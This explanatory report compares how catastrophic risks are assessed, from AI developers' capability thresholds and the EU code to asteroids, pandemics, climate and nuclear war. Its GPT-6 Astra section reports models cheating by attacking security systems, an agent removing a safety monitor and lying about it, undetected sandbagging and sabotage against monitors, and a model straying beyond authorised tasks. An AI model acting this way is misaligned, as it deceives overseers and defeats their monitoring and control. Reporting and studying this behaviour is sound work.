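The clock reflects the board's general view of the world and changes slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, the hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight because the crisis ended before the board could have moved them. In 1963, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests, the hands moved back to 12 minutes. An AI emergency that lasted a few days could also end before the clock changed.

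## How do AI developers and regulators assess catastrophic risk?

AI developers assess risk more narrowly than most of the assessors described so far. They ask whether a particular model could cause severe harm, or help someone else cause it, and whether their safeguards would prevent it. They usually answer by judging whether the model has reached a capability threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of its two danger levels for cyberattacks, and released it two days later with extra safeguards. The same month Anthropic, the developer of Claude, decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new ones. European rules call for a broader assessment but let companies choose much of the method.

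### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the method clearly. For biological weapons, the steps are roughly these:

1. Choose a severe harm, such as a terrorist attack with a known pathogen.
2. State the ability that would make the harm feasible. OpenAI's is giving a "novice" with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021.
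3. Test the model for that ability.
4. If the model has it, apply safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from theft.
5. Judge how much risk remains, and decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, "net new" (people could not cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

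OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no real precedent. In biology, a model would be Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

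### Risk from one model and risk to the world

A model can cross a threshold without telling anyone how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose *n* groups attempt a biological attack each year, and each has a chance *s* of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of succeeding in a catastrophic attack. The total yearly risk is about 1%. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.3% and encourages 10 more groups to try, the risk rises to about 5.8%. If only two groups in the world wanted to attempt such an attack, the risk with the same model would be about 0.6%.

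Tests of the model help to estimate *s* by measuring how much the model helps people with difficult steps. They provide almost no evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder, or how quickly a health service would contain an outbreak. The risk to the world also depends on other companies. OpenAI's precautions will prevent few attacks if attackers can already use a rival's equally capable model without safeguards.

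### The company frameworks

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" that work much like OpenAI's thresholds. The three companies differ more in what they test for than in how their thresholds work.

| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2026 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main domains | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, misalignment | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
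| Levels | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons, and a separate threshold for AI research | One or more critical levels in a domain |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Anthropic, using its own and outside tests | Google's internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) | Stronger safeguards, and a published argument about the remaining risk | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |

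"Misalignment" here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI does not set a separate threshold for misalignment, but lists related abilities, such as a model undermining safeguards or copying itself, as subjects for further research.

The companies also set different thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. The measures differ, but a company whose research had tripled in speed would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

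Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

The new policy relies on public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal required Anthropic to find as many ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful and has a clear test, but the company would not have had to stop anything if it had missed the target.

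A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, a less careful one may produce the same technology slightly later. But under the change, the promise lapses when competitors are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. AINews reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

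Anthropic has since slowed down without a binding promise to do so. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow development somewhat for safety, but outsiders can't tell from it when the company would do so again.

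### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

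OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

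Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a web page was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold. That threshold refers to "many" systems, but the published examples cover only a few, so the company had to generalise. This was a sensible precaution given how widely people use browsers and operating systems.

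The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but did not describe them. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI had to specify the safeguards in a few weeks, with the model already in development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the rating itself never caused a halt.

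The safeguards address both misuse and unauthorised action by the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try again, and if each of five attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also uses separate filters, watches for suspicious accounts and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. The refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of the remaining risk, which could be higher or lower.

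To test whether its models would take unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

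Monitoring is supposed to catch such behaviour, partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Astra seems less inclined to misbehave but better able to hide it, and OpenAI's verdict depends on the first change outweighing the second.

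OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported in September 2026.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has separate thresholds for models that can help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on earlier models (*System Card*, 22 September 2026).

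The case that Opus 5.5 is below the CB-2 threshold rests largely on its modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged to be below it. Opus 5.5 also kept several of the weaknesses behind that judgement, which limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. Comparing each model with the last one is efficient, but a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. Anthropic had also changed its definitions of the CB-2 and AI research thresholds shortly before, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The new definitions are not necessarily looser, but they make earlier and later verdicts harder to compare.

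Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for research on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths, presumably as safe substitutes for weapons work. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

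Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a figure set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the remaining gap the increase from 8.4 to 15 days closed.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about the automation of AI research. The evaluation organisation METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has passed its threshold of 2, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim that Anthropic is below it.

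Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 to be "low". The August report supports this kind of verdict with a chain of claims. For example, it gives four reasons to doubt that the models have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its test results. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

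Combining the four reasons is sound if they could fail independently. But they might fail together if models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

### The European Union's code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's safety rules, which apply to the most advanced models, require developers to identify the "systemic" risks from a model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

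Chin lists the four systemic risks that the code names:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers must also look for other risks. Relevant features include how fast a harm would spread, whether it would set off further harms, and how hard it would be to reverse.

The analysis includes risk modelling and risk estimation, which a capability threshold can leave out. Risk modelling describes the ways a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation judges how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate may be in words, such as "moderate", so a signatory need not calculate a percentage. The code requires "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both claim to comply.

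The code also covers risks that some company frameworks do not. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company handles persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools.

### The main criticisms

The most obvious objection is that companies assess their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic choose the thresholds, run most of the tests, judge the results and earn money from a release. Anthropic's August report even includes a review by Claude, even though the question is whether Claude models can be trusted. This doesn't make the verdicts wrong, and OpenAI did give its own flagship model the worst available rating. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that an internal test can stop a product. But outsiders mostly learn what the companies decide to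 publish.

Capability thresholds also suit sudden harms better than slow ones. OpenAI's condition that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy would probably exclude mass unemployment, at least in its early stages. A gradual loss of human influence might qualify as impossible to remedy, but it would fail the requirement that the danger be measurable by testing the model, because no test of one model can show what happens when thousands of employers and governments depend on many models. Developers do not usually test for three of the six catastrophic risks on Chin's list, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict.

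Few companies state what probability of catastrophe they would accept. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Someone who would tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of such harm each year and someone who would tolerate only 1 in a million could both accept that wording but disagree about whether to release the same model.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in the summer 2025 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a D for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D−, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. The grades cover strategy, monitoring and safety research, so a company could apply all its thresholds correctly to today's models and still fail because it has no credible plan for later ones.

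These grades predate Anthropic's new policy and the training pauses of 2026, and they are the opinion of an organisation that campaigns on the subject. In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting.

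### Outside evaluators and shared limits

Developers have been criticised for assessing their own models, and they have begun to respond by giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will work inside the company. They will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should give outsiders much better information, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

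Amodei wants governments to go further. Mathur reports that he has proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, and testing by public agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could then block models they considered too risky.

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). This would make caution less of a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA reports a log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematics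 problems.

A perplexity limit would not be tied to any particular harm, so it might give some protection against dangers that nobody has thought of. However, perplexity is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity. Companies also measure perplexity on different data.

### Quantitative risk modelling

Researchers are also trying to replace phrases like "sufficiently minimize" with numbers. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. In the first, assessors write out a scenario and estimate the probability and harm at each step. In the second, they use a Bayesian network of linked probabilities to decide where to set a capability threshold.

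The second approach can run the earlier calculation backwards. Suppose a government will accept a 1% yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and expects 20 attempts. Each attempt must then have a success rate of no more than

1 − 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.05%

A developer could look for the level of ability at which novices would exceed that rate, and set the threshold below it. If the government expected 200 attempts, the permitted rate would be ten times lower, so a model acceptable under the first estimate might not be under the second.

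Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method used in cybersecurity, is a partial precedent. Analysts estimate how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack would cost. A computer then draws many random combinations from those estimates to produce a range of likely losses. Companies can check the results against long records of past cyberattacks, but no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks.

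Jackson and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to supply evidence, and lasting institutions to update the risk models as new evidence arrives. They also recommend different levels of disclosure, since a detailed model of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. Their agenda covers misuse and some forms of loss of control but leaves out job losses, so better estimates of this kind would not fill the gap in assessing slower harms. People must also choose whether 1% is acceptable, since risk models can't determine that, and at present developers mostly make this choice implicitly when they release an AI model.

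## How are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes assessed?

Assessors have different kinds of evidence for the five hazards that RAND compared with AI. Asteroids and volcanoes have left craters, ash and sulphur that scientists can date. Natural pandemics have a patchy historical record, and climate scientists have well-tested physical models. Nuclear war has almost no record, and nobody has a reliable model of how leaders would behave in a crisis.

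### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The most recent supereruption, an eruption of the largest class, happened at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago, before recorded history. Willis and colleagues collected estimates, based on two kinds of evidence, of how often such eruptions happen.

Geologists can estimate the average time between supereruptions by dating old deposits of volcanic rock and ash, then dividing the period they cover by the number of supereruptions. A simple count misses eruptions whose deposits have disappeared or remain undiscovered, so the estimate is too long. As researchers corrected for the missing eruptions, their estimates fell from as much as 714,000 years to 17,000.

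The other evidence comes from polar ice, because a very large eruption spreads sulphur around the world and leaves matching layers in Greenland and Antarctica. One study found three eruptions at least as large as Taupō's between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, two of which geologists have not identified in the rocks. It estimated a return period of 14,300 years. The two methods nearly agree despite using different evidence, which is a good reason to trust RAND's figure of about 15,000 years. The range of uncertainty is still wide, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years around the 17,000-year estimate.

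Scientists assess asteroid risk by combining the geological record with surveys of the sky. They count the objects of each size whose orbits cross the Earth's and calculate how often one should hit. The estimated intervals between impacts are uncertain by a factor of about two.

| Event | Average interval | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m wide, able to devastate a city | 100 years | 26% |
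| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Asteroid about 300 m wide, able to devastate a country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide, with global effects | 10 million years | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

These chances assume that the yearly risk is constant, so a long quiet period doesn't make a supereruption "overdue" or more likely next year. The chance that a small asteroid hits the Earth is much higher than the chance that one destroys a city, because most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land.

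For large asteroids, surveys can give a better estimate of the risk than the average impact rate. Astronomers have already found most of those wider than about 1 km that could hit the Earth, and none poses a risk for at least a century. The chance of a 3 km impact in the next 30 years is therefore lower than 3 in a million. The remaining danger comes from undiscovered asteroids and comets. Comets account for less than 1% of the impact risk but may give only months or a few years of warning. Volcanologists can't rule out eruptions a century ahead, but they can watch for warning signs, which might appear weeks or years before a supereruption.

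The effects of a supereruption are less certain than its frequency. Willis and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions to billions of people would die in the longer term, mostly because sulphur in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth and ruin harvests. They have low confidence in this range because there is little rigorous research on how many people would die. The outcome would depend on the volcano's latitude and on how much sulphur it released, and estimates of the amount of sulphur differ by a factor of ten. The chance of a global catastrophe could therefore be lower than 0.2%, which is the chance of the eruption itself.

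### What humanity's survival shows

Adding up the known natural hazards could miss one that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by starting from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably below that as well. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over 30 years, these three rates correspond to extinction risks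 of about 0.2%, 0.03% and 0.003%.

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. The last limit applies less directly to our species, because the genus survived even though the Neanderthals and several of its other species died out.

Humanity's survival record also helps in estimating the extinction risk from supervolcanoes. If supereruptions happen once every 15,000 years, modern humans have lived through about 13. If each had a 50% chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving all 13 would be about 1 in 8,000. Supereruptions therefore probably leave survivors. But those survivors did not depend on farms and world trade, so their survival is weak evidence about whether modern civilisation would recover.

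*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raises a well-known objection to this kind of argument. Any species able to study its past will find that it has survived, however dangerous its world is. The paper concludes that past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate catastrophes that would leave no observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. If species typically went extinct within 1,000 years, the few that developed science in time would have done so unusually quickly and would have short histories, unlike humans. The limits fail only if science can hardly ever appear before a species is nearly 200,000 years old. They consider this implausible because chance affects almost every biological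 and cultural change.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the objection itself is mistaken. He imagines a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet. That none has had a fatal heart attack is little evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had instead randomly picked ten young people on the diet and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

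Thomas argues that humanity's case is closer to the second example, because our long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. He accepts that past frequencies tend to understate how often such events happen, given that we survived, but calculates that the two effects cancel out. Whether one's own existence can count as evidence in this way is a philosophical question. The answer makes little difference to the limits on natural extinction risk, because they hold in most of the models even if the objection is sound.

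None of this applies to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, because our ancestors never faced them.

### Pandemics

Pandemics are frequent enough for researchers to estimate how often each size occurs. For influenza, Willis and colleagues cite a yearly chance of 3% for a pandemic like the mild one in 2009, 1% for one that kills at least 8 in every 10,000 people (nearly 6 million worldwide), and under 0.02% for one at least as deadly as that of 1918. Over 30 years, these chances rise to about 60%, 26% and under 0.6%.

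The last estimate may be too low. It implies that a pandemic like that of 1918 should happen less than once in 5,000 years, so a 110-year period would have only about a 2% chance of including one. Yet the 1918 pandemic happened about a century ago. The world may have been unlucky, or modern medicine may have reduced the danger since then, but the method may also underestimate the worst cases.

Estimates of the worst cases depend heavily on how researchers extend the record beyond the outbreaks they have observed. Beard and colleagues describe two common assumptions. One study assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of more than x deaths is

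P(deaths > x) = e^(−x/m)

where m is the average death toll. Another study assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law:

P(deaths > x) = (x₀/x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest death toll that the researchers count, and α sets how quickly larger tolls become rarer.

Suppose an outbreak has a 10% chance of killing more than 1 million people, whether deaths follow an exponential distribution or a power law with α = 0.5. Its chance of killing more than 10 million would be about 1 in 10 billion under the exponential distribution, but about 3% under the power law. Very large outbreaks are so rare that the historical record may not show which distribution fits better.

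The past is an even poorer guide to engineered pathogens, because the historical death tolls come from microbes that evolved naturally. An attacker could alter a pathogen to make it spread more easily or kill more of its victims. No deliberate pandemic has happened, so researchers have no data to check whether the historical distribution applies to one.

Analysts can instead divide a biological attack into steps. Willis and colleagues list five: acquiring a pathogen, processing it, turning it into a weapon, planning the attack and releasing it. Failure at any step would probably prevent an effective attack. An analyst could estimate the chance of success at each step, given success in the earlier ones, and multiply these chances. However, intent is very hard to measure, and Willis and colleagues think a lack of it may now be the most important barrier because knowledge and equipment have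 become easier to get.

Laboratory accidents are somewhat better documented. One analysis found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious pathogens between 1975 and 2016. The influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed about 700,000 people, may have begun with a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial. Most exposures infect few people or none, so the record is more useful for estimating how often pathogens escape than how often an escape causes a pandemic. The difficulty of estimating the latter is one reason estimates of the risk from influenza research have differed by a factor of more than ten million.

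### Climate change

Climate scientists can model the physics of warming, so they can assess a catastrophe without a past example of it. They start with scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, calculate how much extra heat the atmosphere will trap, and estimate how much the Earth will warm. A key quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The best estimate is 3°C, but values above 5°C remain possible.

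Willis and colleagues reproduce probabilities for this century from the UN Environment Programme, based on current policies and national commitments:

| Warming above pre-industrial temperatures | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | 0% |
| 1.5–2°C | 7% |
| 2–2.5°C | 37% |
| 2.5–3°C | 36% |
| 3–4°C | 19% |
| Above 4°C | 1% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives ordinary words fixed meanings in its reports. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Separate ratings make it harder for readers to mistake weak evidence for a low probability, an error that readers of RAND's findings on AI could easily make.

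The models are much less informative about whether warming would cause societies to collapse. One way it could do so is by reducing food supplies. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the yearly chance that harvests fail in several major farming regions at once, which range from 0.25% to 50% depending on the crops and regions included. Even a reliable figure would not show how governments, traders and neighbouring countries would respond to the shortage.

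An assessor could in principle combine the two parts:

P(collapse) = the sum, over all levels of warming, of P(warming) × P(collapse given that warming)

The table gives a 20% chance of more than 3°C of warming. This part of the total would be 0.02% if the chance of collapse at that level were 0.1%, and 10% if it were 50%. The 0.1% and 50% are invented, and climate models can't show which is closer to the truth because the thresholds at which governments fail are largely unknown.

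Willis and colleagues cite a projection of about 529,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by 2050. A century at that rate would mean 53 million deaths, less than 1% of humanity. The projection doesn't include every way in which wars, migration and crop failures might make one another worse. Moderate warming could also contribute to a collapse, so a small chance of extreme warming doesn't imply a small chance of catastrophe.

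### The chance of nuclear war

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and only one side had them. The 81 years since 1945 without another nuclear war are some evidence that one is unlikely, but they can't rule out a high risk. By the same survival calculation, if the chance of nuclear war were 2.8% a year, the world would still have had a 10% chance of avoiding one for this long. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 30 years is 57%.

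Analysts therefore also count near misses. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches. The yearly chance of war by this route is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war. If there had been five serious near misses in 80 years, and each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the risk over 30 years would be about 2%. With a 20% chance, it would be about 31%. A more careful count would not settle which chance is right, because one analyst may see a near miss as proof of danger and another as proof that the safeguards work. The rate of near misses is also uncertain, because governments keep some incidents secret and may fix the faults that caused them.

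A fault tree breaks the problem down further. For a launch after a false warning, the probability is

P(false alarm) × P(officers believe it, given the alarm) × P(leader launches, given that they believe it)

With invented yearly figures of 5%, 10% and 10%, the result is 0.05%. In a tense crisis, officers and leaders might be readier to expect an attack. If that raised the last two probabilities to 50%, the result would be 1.25%, or 25 times as high. The analyst must also add other routes, such as an unauthorised launch or a conventional war that escalates. The diagram helps identify useful safeguards, but people still have to supply most of the probabilities.

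The mathematician Martin Hellman used this kind of risk analysis to estimate the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that is about 26%, with a range from 9% to 60%.

Experts and forecasters can also give probabilities directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters at 4%. Experts and superforecasters differed much more on the chance of an AI catastrophe. These figures are not directly comparable with Hellman's, because a nuclear war that killed fewer than a tenth of humanity would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

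Willis and colleagues report in their summary that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, although the highest figure in their table of estimates is about 54%. Part of the range comes from compounding. Over the roughly 75 years left in the century, a yearly chance of 0.01% compounds to less than 1%, while a yearly chance of 2.2% compounds to about 81%. Even at the higher rate, there would have been about a 16% chance of no further nuclear war between 1945 and 2026, so the historical record can't rule out either rate. The yearly chance may also change quickly, because it depends on leaders, alliances and weapons. Willis and colleagues expect it to rise over the next decade as arms control weakens and China expands its arsenal.

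### Would nuclear war end humanity?

The chance that nuclear war causes extinction is the chance of the war multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. The second factor depends largely on nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it might block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail around the world. In some models, even a war between India and Pakistan seriously disrupts farming far from the fighting.

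Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Willis and colleagues consider an attack in which 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit each city of at least 10 million people. On worst-case assumptions, this would put up to 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. If only 6% of the soot rose that far, as one study estimated, the total would be below 10 million tonnes. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs produced an estimated 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes of soot.

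Willis and colleagues and RAND's later scenario study both conclude that current nuclear arsenals are unlikely to cause human extinction, although the summary table in Willis and colleagues lists extinction as a possible result. Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, also thinks a severe nuclear winter would destroy civilisation but probably leave survivors. Billions of people could die of hunger even if humanity survived.

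The physicist Bernard Feld's figures imply that radioactive fallout from about 60,000 bombs, each releasing a megaton of energy from nuclear fission, could be lethal over all the Earth's land. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s, but most were much less powerful.

The tournament's experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.074%. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate, the same rough method used for AI, implies that about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction by the experts' estimates and about 2% by the superforecasters'. A high chance of nuclear war therefore does not necessarily mean a high chance of extinction.

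### Where AI fits

AI most resembles nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In all three cases, the catastrophe would be largely unprecedented, the danger depends on human decisions, and the people or systems causing it might adapt to the defences. Assessors must therefore rely heavily on scenarios, incidents and expert judgement. Engineered pandemics are the closer match. Physicists can calculate the blast from a warhead and governments can count missiles, but the full effects of a pathogen or an AI model are much harder to predict.

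| Hazard | Record of events | Causal model | Main method | Size of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters and a growing catalogue of objects | Strong | Return periods, then sky surveys | About a factor of two for impact rates |
| Supervolcanoes | Rock deposits and polar ice | Good for local damage, weak for deaths from famine | Return periods | About a factor of nine across one 95% interval, and more for deaths |
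| Natural pandemics | Many outbreaks, but few very large ones | Moderate | Distributions of past death tolls | Moderate for common sizes, very large for the worst cases |
| Climate change | Measured warming, but no global social collapse | Strong for temperature, weak for collapse | Physical models | A few degrees for warming, unknown for collapse |
| Nuclear war | One war and some near misses | Strong for explosions, disputed for nuclear winter, weak for decisions | Near-miss counts, fault trees and elicitation | From negligible to over 80% for war this century |
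| Engineered pandemics | No deliberate pandemic, some laboratory accidents | Partial | Chains of steps and elicitation | A factor of over ten million between two estimates for laboratory research |
| AI | No catastrophe, some incidents and test results | Weak after the early steps | Scenarios and elicitation | Public estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, for outcomes that differ |

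## Does AI come out as a greater risk than the others?

A few assessors have compared AI with other hazards on a single scale, despite the differences in evidence. AI usually ranks first for extinction risk. For large death tolls short of extinction, skilled forecasters rank nuclear war above AI, and by one measure of lost health AI ranks well below obesity.

### The Lancet Commission

The newest comparison comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. The commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, is one of its chairs.

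The commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission compares a plausible good future with a plausible bad one and adds up the difference from 2025 to 2100, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. The result is an estimate of the harm that better policies could prevent, which can be much less than the total harm.

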